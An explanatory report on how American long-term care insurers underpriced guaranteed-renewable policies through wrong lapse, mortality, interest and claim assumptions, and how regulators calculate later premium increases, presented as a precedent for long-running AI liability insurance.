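# Long-term care insurance repricing as a precedent for insuring AI liability

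## What guaranteed-renewable cover promises, and what AI liability insurance is

Long-term care insurance pays for help when people can no longer manage daily life alone, in a nursing home, an assisted living community or their own home. American insurers have sold it for more than 40 years, much of it under contracts that they cannot cancel but can reprice. They set the early premiums with little data on what the cover would cost, and later raised them, often steeply, on people who had paid for decades. Insurers considering long-running cover for harm from artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar shortage of data, which makes long-term care insurance a possible precedent.

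Lon and Mary Jo Cooke, an elderly couple in Michigan, face one such increase. In November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that they must choose between paying 92 percent more and accepting less cover, according to IANS's *US retirees face rising care insurance bills* (2026). The increase would take their combined annual premium to $10,826 in 2029, which implies a premium of about $5,640 before the increase. Their insurer, Brighthouse Financial, told the Journal that it recognized the challenge of higher premiums and had offered policyholders ways to adjust their cover.

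### What a long-term care policy pays for, and when

Long-term care is help with things like bathing, dressing and eating, rather than treatment for an illness. Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, generally does not pay when this is the only help a person needs. Medicaid, a public program, pays only for people whose income and assets are low enough. Private insurance pays for 8 percent of the country's spending on long-term care, compared with 44 percent for Medicaid and 14 percent for families out of pocket, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The State of Long-Term Care Insurance* (2025). The typical buyer of private insurance has too much saved to qualify for Medicaid but not enough to pay comfortably for years of care. The median price of a private room in a nursing home was $129,575 a year in a November 2025 survey reported in *LTC Insurance Premium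 Increases*, a page by Genworth, another large seller of these policies.

Long-term care bills are insurable because not everyone incurs them. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Understanding Premium Rate Increases* (2016) cites federal estimates that about half of Americans turning 65 will need long-term care and that one in seven adults will need it for more than five years. The Academy's 2025 brief cites a figure of over 70 percent for people over 65. The estimated frequency seems to depend on what counts as need.

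The Internal Revenue Code's *Treatment of qualified long-term care insurance* sets the terms for policies that get favorable tax treatment. Before such a policy pays, a licensed health practitioner must certify that the person either is unable, for at least 90 days, to perform at least two "activities of daily living" without substantial help, or needs substantial supervision because of severe cognitive impairment. Old age or a diagnosis alone is not enough. The six activities are eating, toileting, transferring (such as getting from bed to chair), bathing, dressing and continence.

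Brighthouse's *Actuarial Memorandum for the LTC4 Tax-Qualified Comprehensive Product* (2017) describes a policy of this kind, though not necessarily the Cookes' own. Insurance agents and subsidiaries of Citigroup sold it in Maryland between 1998 and 2001. Buyers chose a maximum daily benefit, a waiting period of 20, 60 or 100 days, and a benefit period that lasted two, three or five years or had no limit. Nearly a third of those who still held the policy at the end of 2016 had chosen the unlimited period. Buyers could also add a rider that raised the daily benefit each year, and 45 percent of the remaining holders had one with compound increases. A benefit of $150 a day bought in 1999 would grow to about $560 by 2026 with 5 percent compound increases, but would still be $150 without the rider. The median private room in Genworth's survey works out at $355 a day.

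Premiums on this policy were level and payable for life. A level premium is meant to stay constant, even though policyholders rarely claim at 60 and often do at 85. The insurer therefore collects more than it needs in the early years and builds a fund for the later ones. In the Brighthouse memorandum, 71 percent of policyholders had bought between the ages of 53 and 67. According to the Academy's 2016 brief, the average purchase age is 57, and insurers must project more than 50 years ahead because some people draw benefits past 100. *Brighthouse Life Insurance Company*, a Connecticut Insurance Department notice about one requested increase, contrasts medical insurance premiums, which cover only the coming year, with long-term care premiums, which cover expenses "sometimes 20 years in the future."

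An error in the original price can go unnoticed for most of that time. Leaving is also costly for the holder. With narrow exceptions, tax-qualified policies cannot have a cash surrender value, so someone who lapses (stops paying and gives up the cover) gets no share of the fund.

### Three kinds of renewal promise

Section 10236 of the California Insurance Code requires every long-term care policy to be either noncancelable or guaranteed renewable. In both cases, the holder can keep the policy by paying on time, and the insurer cannot change the coverage on its own. The insurer also cannot change the premium on a noncancelable policy. It can change the premium on a guaranteed renewable policy, but only for everyone in the same class, which it must define when it issues the policy.

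Much other insurance comes with a weaker promise. The contract runs for a year, and then the insurer may offer a new price or decline to renew. Corporate Finance Institute's *Guaranteed Renewable* uses the term "optionally renewable" for personal insurance that the insurer may end at the anniversary.

| | May the insurer refuse to renew? | May it raise the premium? | Who bears the cost if claims were underestimated? |
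|---|---|---|---|
| Noncancelable | No | No | The insurer, for as long as the policy lasts |
| Guaranteed renewable | No | Yes, for a whole class | Policyholders who keep paying, as far as regulators allow; the insurer bears the rest |
| Ordinary annual renewal | Yes, at the end of the year | Yes, at each renewal | The insurer for the current year; after that the buyer, through a higher price or the loss of cover |

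Suppose an insurer expects claims worth $28,000 on each policy over its lifetime and they turn out to be worth $42,000. If the policy is noncancelable, the insurer cannot raise premiums and must cover the extra $14,000 from its own profits and capital. If it runs out of money, its policyholders bear part of the loss. If the policy is guaranteed renewable, the insurer can raise premiums to recover some or all of the $14,000 from the people still paying. An insurer that sells annual policies loses only the past year's shortfall, because it can use the higher estimate to set the next year's price.

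Under the rule about classes, a policyholder who develops dementia at 70 keeps the cover at the same rate as a healthy neighbor with the same policy. Annual renewal does not offer this protection. Genworth's question-and-answer sheet for customers, *LTC Insurance Premium Increases* (2026), states that premiums never rise because of one person's health, age or claims. The company can raise them only on a group of policies with similar characteristics and benefits, issued in the same state on the same policy form. The state of issue still governs if the policyholder moves away.

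That answer is accurate, and I suspect many holders find it cold comfort.

Once an insurer stops selling a policy, no younger buyers join the class and its members age together, so even an increase that isn't based on age takes effect when nearly all of them are old. In Maryland, Brighthouse and its predecessors raised premiums on the policy described above by 15 percent five times, a compound increase of 101 percent. Someone who bought the policy at 60 in 1999 was about 78 when the fifth increase took effect in 2017.

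Insurers also generally need a state regulator's approval to raise premiums, even when the contract allows the increase. In January 2022 the Connecticut Insurance Department rejected Brighthouse's request to raise premiums by 97.5 percent on about 6,400 policies from 1990 to 2001. When a regulator refuses an increase, the insurer has to cover the costs that the increase would have paid for, at least until it asks again.

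Buyers did not always understand what they had agreed to. Milton and Joan Wallack of Connecticut bought a policy from Travelers in 1995 for just under $5,000 a year, and their agent told them that the price was unlikely to rise, according to Hartford Business Journal's *High premiums slow long term care insurance sales to a trickle*. The policy later passed to MetLife and then to Brighthouse. Increases of 39 percent in 2011, 20 percent in 2014 and 10 percent in 2015 together raised the premium by 83 percent, and more followed. Some states have since tightened disclosure rules. For policies issued from June 2007 on, Michigan Legislature's *The Insurance Code of 1956* requires insurers to tell applicants that premiums may rise, to list increases on similar policies over the past ten years, and to give 45 days' notice of a new increase.

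The Academy argues in its 2016 brief that insurers would not have offered this cover without the ability to adjust premiums. That is plausible for a promise that runs 50 years, though the argument comes from the profession that set the prices. Being able to adjust premiums also reduces what a pricing mistake costs the insurer, and buyers cannot easily tell whether an estimate is cautious or hopeful.

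### How liability insurance works

Long-term care insurance pays the policyholder's own bills, while liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to somebody else. If a customer slips in a shop and sues, the shop's liability insurer usually pays for the legal defense and any settlement or judgment. Insurers call the customer a third party because the contract is between the shop and the insurer. How much the insurer pays depends on whether the law holds the shop responsible and how a court values the injury, and both can change after the insurer has set its price.

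Policy limits cap what the insurer pays, commonly with one amount for each claim and another for all claims in the policy period. If a firm has a $5 million limit and owes $8 million, it has to pay the other $3 million itself.

Each policy covers a fixed period, usually a year, so the contract must also specify what has to happen in that period for the policy to apply. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the period, whenever the claim is made. A claims-made policy covers claims first made during the period, usually for acts after a stated retroactive date.

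Suppose a firm's software injures a patient in 2027 and the patient sues in 2031. With occurrence cover, the firm's 2027 insurer pays, even if the firm has since switched insurers. With claims-made cover, its 2031 insurer pays, provided the policy's retroactive date is no later than the injury. If the firm let its claims-made cover end in 2030, it has no cover for the lawsuit unless it bought an extension for late claims.

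The choice of trigger determines who pays for a bad estimate of losses. An insurer that sells occurrence cover in 2027 collects one premium and cannot charge more for that cover in 2031, when it learns what such injuries cost. For that one year of harm, it is much like the seller of a noncancelable policy. A claims-made insurer can change its price or withdraw every year, so the insured firm bears the risk that cover will become more expensive or unavailable at the next renewal.

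Late claims also mean that an insurer cannot judge a year's business by the cash it has paid out. It holds reserves for claims that are open, and a further reserve for harm that has already happened but that nobody has yet reported ("incurred but not reported"). Long-term care actuaries work the same way. In the Brighthouse memorandum the loss ratio for a given year, with every amount discounted to that year, is

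(payments so far + reserve for open claims + reserve for unreported claims) ÷ premiums earned.

If an insurer collects $100 in premium for a year, pays $40 in claims, and reserves $25 for open claims and $15 for unreported ones, its loss ratio is 80 percent. If the unreported claims turn out to be $45 instead, the ratio is 110 percent and the insurer has lost money on that year. The result can therefore depend on the estimate of unreported claims, which is the least certain of these numbers and even less certain for a new kind of harm.

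### Who buys AI liability cover

AI liability insurance covers a policyholder's liability for harm that an AI system causes or contributes to. Possible buyers include the developers of AI models, the software firms that build products on them, and the much larger number of businesses that only use those products, such as hospitals, banks, law firms and shops. A claimant might allege physical injury from a machine or from bad medical advice, money lost through a wrong answer, discrimination in hiring or lending, defamation, a breach of privacy or copyright infringement. A firm's existing general, professional or cyber policies may cover some of these claims, unless the insurer has excluded AI. Affirmative AI cover expressly names such losses. Liability insurance does not pay for a firm's own lost revenue when its AI system fails.

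A business that expects to run an AI system for ten years may want cover it can count on for that long. To sell it, an insurer would have to commit itself on renewal, price or both before seeing many of the losses. Long-term care insurers also set their prices before they knew their losses. What can a seller of long-running cover learn from them, and how far does a right to raise the price later make up for not knowing the losses at the start?

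## How the original premiums were set and which assumptions failed

To set a level premium, an actuary estimates all the claims and all the premiums that a group of policies will produce over its life. Many of those payments lie decades ahead, so the actuary converts each one into its present value, the sum that would grow into it with interest. The insurer also chooses a target lifetime loss ratio, which is the share of premiums that it expects to pay out in claims, with both at present value. The premium then has to satisfy

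present value of expected premiums = present value of expected claims ÷ target lifetime loss ratio.

Most states used to require expected claims to be at least 60 percent of premiums, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' 2016 brief. At 60 percent, a policy with expected claims worth $28,000 needs premiums worth about $46,700, with the difference covering commissions, administration and profit. *Long-Term Care Insurance* (Eaton 2016), a study for the Society of Actuaries, collected the pricing assumptions that six insurers used in 2000, 2007 and 2014. In 2000 the insurers allowed on average 12.6 percent of premiums for commissions, 20 percent for administration and 10 percent for margin, which left a little under 60 percent for claims.

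The arithmetic of setting a premium is easy, but it relies on four difficult forecasts: how many policyholders will drop their coverage, how many will die before they need care, how much care the rest will use, and what the fund will earn.

### Why lapses lower a level premium

An insurer that expects many policyholders to let their policies lapse can charge everyone less from the start, because it expects the money they forfeit to pay part of the claims of those who stay.

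Suppose that 100 people buy the same policy and pay the same premium at the start of each of 20 years. At the end of the twentieth year, each remaining holder costs the insurer $60,000. Nobody dies, the fund earns 6 percent a year, and the insurer has no expenses and takes no profit, so its target loss ratio is 100 percent. If 5 percent of the remaining holders lapse each year, 36 are left when the claims fall due. For each original buyer, the claims have a present value of

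$60,000 × 0.95²⁰ ÷ 1.06²⁰ ≈ $6,707.

A premium of $1 a year has a present value of

1 + (0.95 ÷ 1.06) + (0.95 ÷ 1.06)² + … + (0.95 ÷ 1.06)¹⁹ ≈ $8.56,

because fewer people pay each year and later payments count for less. Dividing $6,707 by 8.56 gives a premium of about $784.

A holder who pays $784 a year for 20 years contributes about $30,600, including interest. The other $29,400 of that person's claim comes from the 64 people who left.

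If only 1 percent lapse each year, 82 people remain, and the insurer needs a premium of about $1,356, or 73 percent more. If it has already sold the policy at $784, the fund ends up about $0.7 million larger than planned because more people keep paying, but the 46 additional claims cost $2.8 million. The insurer then has $2.8 million in the fund and owes $4.9 million.

Lower investment returns make the shortfall worse:

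| Lapses a year | Interest | Holders left after 20 years | Level premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 36 of 100 | $784 |
| 5% | 4% | 36 of 100 | $1,016 |
| 1% | 6% | 82 of 100 | $1,356 |
| 1% | 4% | 82 of 100 | $1,718 |

An insurer that got both assumptions wrong in this way would have charged less than half the premium it needed, even if it had predicted the cost of care exactly.

Actuaries call a product like this "lapse-supported", and they knew about the danger early. *Lapse-supported pricing* quotes an actuary who, at a Society of Actuaries meeting in May 1991, recalled explaining the practice to a boss. The boss asked what the actuaries were going to do about it. The actuary replied that they would perhaps do nothing, because the people designing such products were probably getting raises and promotions. The remark seems to have been about life insurance, but the mechanism is the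 same in long-term care insurance.

### Lapses

Insurers that sold long-term care policies in the 1990s commonly assumed that 8 percent of holders would lapse in the first year and 4 percent a year after that. In practice, about 4 percent lapsed in the first year, and the rate then fell to about 0.5 percent a year. *The State of Long-Term Care Insurance* (Bodnar 2016), a study published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), takes these figures from a 2013 federal report. The later rates matter most because they apply for many years. After 20 years, 44 of 100 holders remain if 4 percent lapse each year, compared with 90 if 0.5 percent do.

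Long-term care insurance had almost no history, so the 4 percent lapse rate had to come from elsewhere. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, insurers in the 1980s and 1990s often took their lapse and death rates from other insurance products. Eaton adds that the early lapse rates resembled those on annuities because insurers thought the two products had similar benefits.

Long-term care policyholders had stronger reasons to keep their policies. Unlike life insurance customers, they get no cash value if they drop them, as Aizawa and Ko note in their economic study of this market, *Dynamic Pricing Regulation and Welfare in Insurance Markets* (2023). Replacing a policy also becomes difficult with age, because insurers screen applicants' health strictly, seldom accept anyone over 75 and almost always reject people over 80. Across the industry, 2.7 percent of policies lapsed each year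 from 2005 to 2007 and 2 percent from 2008 to 2011. The rate settled at about 1 percent after a policy's tenth year.

Insurers could have seen both of these reasons when they set the price, since they wrote the contracts and did the screening. They also paid agents to keep customers. According to Eaton, the typical agent in 2000 earned 70 percent of the first year's premium, 10 percent of each premium through the ninth year and 7 percent after that. These renewal commissions were meant partly to encourage people to keep their policies. Once insurers saw how few people were leaving, they shifted the money toward the first year, raising the first-year commission to 100 percent of the premium by 2007.

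### Deaths

A holder who dies without having needed care also leaves money in the fund for the others, so overestimating the death rate does the same damage as overestimating the lapse rate. Insurers in 2000 typically started from a 1994 mortality table for group annuity holders and adjusted it for the good health of newly screened buyers. By 2014 they were assuming death rates 28 percent lower. If insurers expected 2 percent of holders to die each year and only 1.44 percent did, the effect on the number remaining would be about the same as overestimating the lapse rate by half a point.

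Bodnar writes that most insurers saw death rates well below what they had assumed for older products, and that even small deviations can cause severe losses. People also lived longer after they became disabled, so they drew benefits for longer.

Fred Andersen, chief life actuary at Minnesota's Department of Commerce, described the combined result in a June 2026 interview (Bohn 2026, *Rate Increases for Long-Term Care Insurance*). In many cases, he said, three times as many people as expected still held their policies at the ages when most claims occur. Lower lapse rates alone could explain most of this. In the example above, the lower lapse rate leaves 2.3 times as many policyholders after 20 years and would leave 2.8 times as many after 25. Lower death rates could easily account for the rest.

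### Investment returns

According to Bodnar, insurers in the 1990s generally assumed that their funds would earn 5 to 8 percent a year, but by 2016 the funds were earning 2 to 4 percent. The assumption did not look reckless at the time. Forte, in *Writing Long-Term Care in a Short-Term World*, recalls that the 20-year corporate bonds these insurers typically held yielded about 9 percent in 1989, and that 30-year Treasury bonds still paid 8 percent in 1994.

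An insurer could not lock in those yields for the whole life of a policy, because it had yet to receive most of the premiums and would have to invest them at whatever rate the market offered in 2005 or 2015. Claims on a group of policies peak about 40 years after sale, according to Marc Glickman of the long-term care insurer LifeCare Assurance (Reinsurance News, 2016). The returns an insurer earns 20 to 40 years after it sets the price therefore matter most. Rates have since recovered, but Andersen said in 2026 that low returns still hurt most older blocks, though less than in the early 2020s.

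### Morbidity

Morbidity combines how many people claim, how long they claim for, and how much of the daily maximum they use. Insurers had few long-term care claims of their own, so they often turned to public data. In 2000, many insurers still relied on the 1985 National Nursing Home Survey to price policies, reducing its rates to allow for health screening. In *Trends in Long-Term-Care Product Design and Pricing Issues* (Herman, Martin and Yee, 1999), Roger Martin of the insurer UNUM described using the company's large database of disability claims to project long-term care costs.

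The public data generally did not cover assisted living, which became a popular alternative to nursing homes. According to figures in Eaton, the expected stay was 33 months in assisted living and 25 months in a nursing home, though assisted living cost less than half as much per month. The growth of assisted living presumably hurt insurers most when it attracted people who would otherwise have delayed or avoided entering a nursing home. The criteria doctors use to diagnose Alzheimer's disease and other cognitive impairments also changed, which can affect who qualifies for benefits.

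The errors were largest at very old ages. By 2014, insurers were assuming claim costs 15 percent higher at age 80, 45 percent higher at 90 and 25 percent higher at 100 than they had assumed in 2000.

Generous benefits increased the cost of these mistakes. The American Academy of Actuaries' 2025 brief calls the generous policies of the late 1990s and early 2000s, many with unlimited benefit periods, a significant contributor to later premium increases. If a policy pays for at most three years, a claimant who needs care for eight years costs the insurer no more than one who needs it for four, but if the benefit period is unlimited, the insurer pays for all eight.

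The share of the daily maximum that people will use is still hard to forecast. Andersen gave the example of whether care in 2035 will cost 70 or 80 percent of the maximum, which depends on a decade of inflation in wages and care prices. Claims would be 14 percent higher at 80 percent than at 70.

### Which error cost the most

Eaton's six insurers provide the clearest record of how the assumptions changed:

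| Average assumption for new policies | 2000 | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses a year in a policy's later years | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Death rates (2000 = 100) | 100 | 90 | 72 |
| Investment return | 6.4% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Claim costs (2000 = 100) | 100 | 117 | 154 |
| Explicit margin for worse claims | None | 5–10% | 5–17% |
| Premium for the same benefits (2000 = 100) | 100 | 125 | 215 |

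Premiums rose partly because insurers demanded a higher return on their own money, 25 percent a year in 2014 compared with 10 percent in 2000, so not all of the increase corrected a mistake. The six insurers in the averages had all sold this insurance continuously for at least 15 years. The averages therefore exclude insurers that had quit the market, some of which may have priced more optimistically.

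Industry writers usually rank lapses as the biggest cause of underpricing in older policies. Glickman does so, as does an article in the trade magazine Broker World, which ranks falling interest rates second. Glickman ranks morbidity last and shows assumed claim costs rising only about 25 percent between 2000 and 2014. That is hard to reconcile with the 54 percent in Eaton's report, which draws on the same six insurers. Glickman's chart covers policies with a three-year benefit period, which may explain some of the gap, since that limit reduces the added cost of longer claims. The Academy's 2016 brief supports the higher figure. It puts the claim costs assumed in 2000 at 70 percent of those in a large industry study, and the ones assumed in 2014 at 108 percent, which is also a 54 percent increase.

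The ranking depends on which of these figures is used. If claim costs rose by 54 percent, all other factors together raised premiums by about 40 percent (1.54 × 1.40 ≈ 2.15). If claim costs rose by 25 percent, the other factors raised premiums by about 72 percent.

Bodnar's illustrative block shows how sensitive the price is to each assumption. An insurer that discovers the problem in the tenth year must raise premiums 11 percent to offset future losses if claims are 10 percent higher than expected, 8 percent if the lapse rate is one percentage point lower, and 7 percent if the investment return is one point lower. If all three happen at once, it needs a 28 percent increase, slightly more than the sum, because the errors compound. Insurers in the 1990s overestimated lapse rates in later policy years by about three and a half points and investment returns by three or four, so those two errors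 alone could cause severe losses.

The reasons that insurers gave regulators rank in a different order. The American Association for Long-Term Care Insurance's *Facts about Long-term Care Insurance Rate Increases* reports figures from the actuarial firm Milliman. Low lapses made up 31 percent of the reasons, more claims than expected 29 percent, longer claims 20 percent, and investment returns 3 percent. Forte notes that most state regulators do not accept low returns as grounds for an increase, so the 3 percent figure is a poor measure of how much low returns cost insurers. The 29 percent for more frequent claims also conflicts with Glickman, who found that slightly fewer people claimed than insurers had assumed and that the problem was how long claims lasted.

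The disagreement probably depends partly on when losses were measured and when policies were priced. According to Andersen, low lapse and death rates were the main causes of losses until about ten years ago, because their effects appear while most policyholders are still paying premiums and few are claiming. The effects of morbidity appear later. The usual ranking is probably right for policies from the early 1990s, which assumed 4 percent lapse rates. Insurers that priced policies in 2000 had already corrected part of the lapse error, so claims were more likely to be the larger problem.

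### Why the errors stayed hidden

People typically buy long-term care insurance between ages 55 and 60 and claim after 80, so Andersen counts 20 to 25 years in which the policies were in force but produced little claims data that actuaries could give much weight when revising their estimates. An insurer that began selling in 1990 could not have tested its claim assumptions well until about 2010, and by then it would have sold 20 years of policies based on them.

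The early results also looked good. In the first years of a block of policies, the fund grows even if it is growing too slowly to cover later claims. New buyers have just passed a health screening, so they claim less than other people their age. In 2000, insurers typically assumed that the screening would halve claims at first and that the effect would wear off over five years. Insurers could therefore learn very little about claims in a policy's twenty-fifth year from low claims in its third.

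Errors in the lapse assumption should have been easier to spot, since every insurer knows how many customers stopped paying last year. But the most important lapse rate is the one among people who have held a policy for ten years or more, and insurers could not observe that rate for policies sold in 1992 until 2002. According to Andersen, some companies acknowledged the problem in the early 2000s and others only in the early 2010s. The second group is harder to excuse, because by then the data had been accumulating for years.

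Between 2000 and 2014, the six insurers' claims data on people over 80 who had held their policies for at least ten years grew 70-fold. Because random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data, Eaton treats the later estimates as a little more than eight times as credible. But data on people aged 85 and over were still thin in 2026. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the evidence further, because claims fell for about two years and that period was a poor guide to the future.

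Many large insurers were still underestimating claims well into the 2010s. In *The Effect of Political Frictions on Long-term Care Insurance*, Liu and Liu (2020) compared actual claims at the 15 largest insurers from 2009 to 2015 with the claims expected under the pricing assumptions that regulators had approved. Actual claims were higher in most cases, and most of the companies did not close the gap over those years.

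The companies may no longer have believed their old forecasts. Liu and Liu suspect that regulators were slow to let them change prices. If so, an insurer could have known that its approved assumptions were wrong but been unable to act on it. Liu and Liu also write that insurers reported expected claims only in filings from 1997 to 2008, which is hard to reconcile with a comparison of later years. The direction of the gap fits the other evidence, but its size is less reliable.

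### What insurers could have known

To avoid judging the original assumptions by hindsight, Eaton's study examined what an actuary in 2000 could reasonably have expected. Its model started with the average assumptions of that year and varied claims and lapses at random, with more variation where insurers had less data. The standard deviation it used for claim costs was 31 percent for 2000 and 9 percent for 2014.

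Based on the information available in 2000, the model gave a 40 percent chance that insurers would need to raise premiums, with an average increase of 34 percent when they did. For policies priced in 2014, the chance was 10 percent. The researchers left out investment returns and relied on their own judgment for several inputs. They also wanted to reassure agents that new policies were safer than old ones, so they had some interest in a high figure for 2000. Still, a 40 percent chance is substantial for a product that sellers marketed as having a level premium.

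The 40 percent applies to the whole industry at once. Eaton compares it to a forecast of rain, which falls on every house in a neighborhood or on none. Selling more policies does not average out this aggregate risk. More policyholders make an insurer's total claims more predictable if it knows that a quarter of them will need care. But if it expects a quarter and the true figure is a third, having more policyholders only increases the loss.

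Forte makes a related distinction between process risk, the ordinary randomness of events whose odds are roughly known, and parameter risk, where insurers do not know the odds. Forte puts long-term care in the first group and artificial intelligence in the second, along with terrorism and cybercrime. Long-term care insurance may fit the first group today, but the policies of the 1990s did not, because their sellers were wrong about the odds of almost everything that determined the price.

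### Honest error or deliberate underpricing

Did insurers misjudge the cost, or did they sell cheaply on purpose, knowing that they could raise the price later?

Long-term care policies were still selling well in 1999 when Robert Yee, an actuary at GE Financial Assurance, told a panel that regulators were very concerned about companies lowering their prices, "intentionally or unintentionally", and later using the guaranteed renewable provision to raise them (Herman et al.).

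Aizawa and Ko explain why an insurer might start with a low premium and raise it later. In their simplest model, an insurer sells a policy in one period and learns in the next what claims will cost. If buyers understood that the price could change, they would pay extra for a promise to keep it steady, so the insurer would have a reason to make that promise. But buyers who already expect a constant price would pay nothing extra for the promise, so the insurer does better to stay free to reprice. It can attract customers with a low premium and raise it once they are too old to find another policy.

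Some evidence suggests that buyers were this trusting. Aizawa and Ko cite a 2015 survey in which fewer than 20 percent of policyholders knew that their insurer had raised premiums on other customers. In a 2011 survey, only 58 percent of respondents were concerned about possible increases. The 60 percent rule set a minimum for claims as a share of premiums, which stopped insurers from charging too much but not from charging far too little.

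All of this shows that insurers had a motive, but not that they acted on it. The same model also includes an innocent explanation, which is that an insurer may have to raise premiums after bad news to keep the capital that regulators require.

Jesse Slome, who heads the American Association for Long-Term Care Insurance, rejects the suggestion of intent and argues in InsuranceNewsNet's *Birth of LTCi* that the assumptions were reasonable but turned out to be wrong. Slome speaks for the industry, but regulators have given similar accounts. According to IANS, the NAIC attributes the trouble with older policies to the limited experience on which insurers based their prices. The State of Maine's *Regulatory Options for Addressing Issues in Long-term Care Insurance* describes companies that failed to anticipate health care costs, low interest rates, low lapse rates and long lives.

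The losses are good evidence that insurers underpriced by mistake. A company that did it on purpose would have had to plan to sell policies for some 20 years that would lose money over their lifetimes, then rely on regulators to let it recover the money from people in their eighties. Few executives would choose such a plan, but it is less absurd than it sounds because the losses take a long time to appear. An underpriced policy brings in cash in its early years, and the managers who benefit from the sales may have retired before the claims arrive.

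The timing of the increases is better evidence, and it suggests that some insurers did not know about the lapse problem, or did not want to know. An insurer that had always meant to raise premiums would have started early, when most of its customers were still paying and a modest increase could raise a lot of money. Some companies did not acknowledge the problem until the 2010s, when they needed much larger increases.

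Competition probably caused much of the underpricing, though no one planned it. The Broker World article concedes that claim assumptions were more aggressive in the 1990s because companies were after market share, and Eaton writes that greater competition in 2000 "fueled much lower premiums". At that time, the most expensive insurer charged twice as much as the cheapest for the same benefits. Many buyers would have chosen a cheaper policy, so the most optimistic insurers would have sold the most policies even if insurers' forecasts had been correct on average. A right to raise premiums later makes this worse, because an insurer that wins sales with an optimistic forecast can later pass part of the cost of its mistake on to policyholders.

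Honest error and competitive optimism seem to explain the original premiums better than a deliberate scheme does, although some companies may have been more cynical. But even an insurer that is honestly uncertain about its costs can mislead customers about the price. When Andersen's department reviewed requests for increases in Minnesota, companies could not show that they had warned buyers that premiums might double or more. Andersen believes they either knew more about that possibility when they sold the policies or should have known.

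## How a premium increase on existing policyholders is calculated

When an insurer finds that its forecasts were wrong, it must calculate a new premium, and state regulators must decide how much of the cost of the mistake its customers should pay. Each state long made this decision in its own way. On December 11, 2025, the NAIC, through which the states coordinate, adopted a single method for reviewing increases that an insurer seeks in many states. The method produces a recommendation, which each state is free to ignore. The NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025) contains the full text.

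### From new projections to a letter

The insurer first replaces its original assumptions about lapses, deaths, claims and interest with current ones. It then projects the block's premiums and claims year by year, typically for 40 to 50 years, according to a draft of NAIC's *Long-Term Care Insurance Multistate Rate Review Framework* (2024) that preceded the adopted text. The projection must leave out any reaction to the increase, such as policyholders dropping their coverage.

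In the example from the previous section, the insurer charged $784 a year because it expected 5 percent of holders to lapse annually, but only 1 percent did. With interest still at 6 percent, claims now have a present value of $15,302 for each original buyer, while premiums at the old rate are worth $8,839. The lifetime loss ratio is 173 percent instead of the intended 100 percent.

The insurer then files for an increase on each policy form in each state where it sold the policy. Under the Texas Insurance Code's *Review; Approval or Disapproval of Premium Rates*, for instance, an insurer may not use a rate until the commissioner has approved it. An insurer that wants an increase in at least 20 states, affecting at least 5,000 policyholders, can first ask for a joint review by a team of five to seven state actuaries. It submits its original and current assumptions, every past increase, how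 much of the new increase is due to each changed assumption, and its letter to policyholders. Fred Andersen, the Minnesota regulator who helped lead the team, told Bohn that the assumptions may not be more pessimistic than those the insurer uses to test its reserves. An insurer therefore cannot forecast high claims to justify a higher premium while forecasting lower claims to justify a smaller reserve.

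The team checks the assumptions, calculates an increase and sends a draft to the states, which have about three weeks to comment. It aims for the same rate for the same benefits in every state. Suppose two policyholders in different states each started at $1,000. The first state has already approved a 50 percent increase, which brought the rate to $1,500, and the second has approved none. If the team decides that the rate should be $2,000, it recommends an increase of 33 percent in the first state and 100 percent in the second. It doesn't try to recover what policyholders in the second state saved in the meantime.

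After a state approves an increase, the insurer writes to its policyholders, usually offering a choice between paying the higher premium and reducing their benefits. Andersen argues that the letter must disclose any further increases already planned. A policyholder who knows about one 20 percent increase, but not about two more that the insurer and the state expect to follow, cannot make that choice sensibly.

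### What a late correction costs

Regulators compare the existing premium with two others. The if-knew premium is what the insurer would have charged at the start with today's information. The make-up premium is what it must charge from now on to return the block to its original lifetime loss ratio. In the NAIC text, with PV for present value, the two increases are

if-knew increase = [PV(claims) ÷ PV(premiums)] ÷ original lifetime loss ratio − 1

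make-up increase = {[PV(claims) ÷ original lifetime loss ratio] − PV(past premiums)} ÷ PV(future premiums) − 1.

Past premiums include any increases policyholders have already paid. Future premiums are calculated at the original rate, so the make-up result is the cumulative increase since the policy was sold.

For the $784 policy, the if-knew increase is 15,302 ÷ 8,839 − 1, or 73 percent, which gives the $1,356 that the insurer should have charged from the beginning. If it corrects the error after ten years, past premiums are worth $5,873 for each original buyer and future premiums at the old rate are worth $2,966. The make-up increase is

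(15,302 − 5,873) ÷ 2,966 − 1 ≈ 218 percent.

The shortfall is the same whenever the insurer acts. It is $15,302 minus $8,839, or about $6,462 for each original buyer, in money of the day the policy was sold. Delay reduces the future premiums that can carry it:

| Years before the correction | Value of future premiums at the old rate | Increase needed | New premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8,839 | 73% | $1,356 |
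| 5 | $5,406 | 120% | $1,720 |
| 10 | $2,966 | 218% | $2,491 |
| 15 | $1,232 | 524% | $4,893 |

After 15 years, only five payments remain, 14 of the 100 buyers have left, and the remaining payments have little time to earn interest. The insurer must raise $6,462 from premiums worth $1,232.

For someone who keeps the policy for all 20 years, paying $784 a year for ten years and $2,491 a year for the next ten costs only about 3 percent more, discounted at 6 percent, than paying $1,356 a year throughout. But holders benefit from the lower early premiums only if they saved and invested the $573 difference each year, and nobody had told them they would need it. Delaying the increase hurts them mostly by moving the cost into old age, when many have stopped earning and cannot buy another policy.

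### The shrinking block

The example leaves out deaths and puts all claims in the final year, so most buyers remain to share the cost. In a real block of policies, people claim and die throughout. Many former policyholders paid too little for years and then drew benefits, and the insurer can't collect the shortfall from them. If it raises premiums enough to restore the original loss ratio, the remaining policyholders must cover those losses as well as their own.

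Suppose a block has lost $1 million on past policyholders. Spreading that loss over 50 remaining policyholders comes to $20,000 each, but if only ten remain, it comes to $100,000 each, though nothing about their own policies has changed. Regulators call this the shrinking-block problem, and it led them to look for alternatives to the pure loss-ratio method. Another objection in the NAIC text is that an insurer that can always get back to a 60 percent loss ratio has less reason to set its initial premiums carefully.

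Very late increases may also do little for the insurer. NAIC's *Long-Term Care Actuarial (B) Working Group* (2023) reports that Tomasz Serbinowski, a Utah regulator, told colleagues a 50 percent increase on a block with few remaining policyholders might lower the lifetime loss ratio by only 0.1 percent. Insurers answered with figures from a block of more than 3,000 policyholders, in which people over 80 paid almost half of the premiums. They estimated that an 80-year-old would pay seven more annual premiums on average and an 85-year-old five or six.

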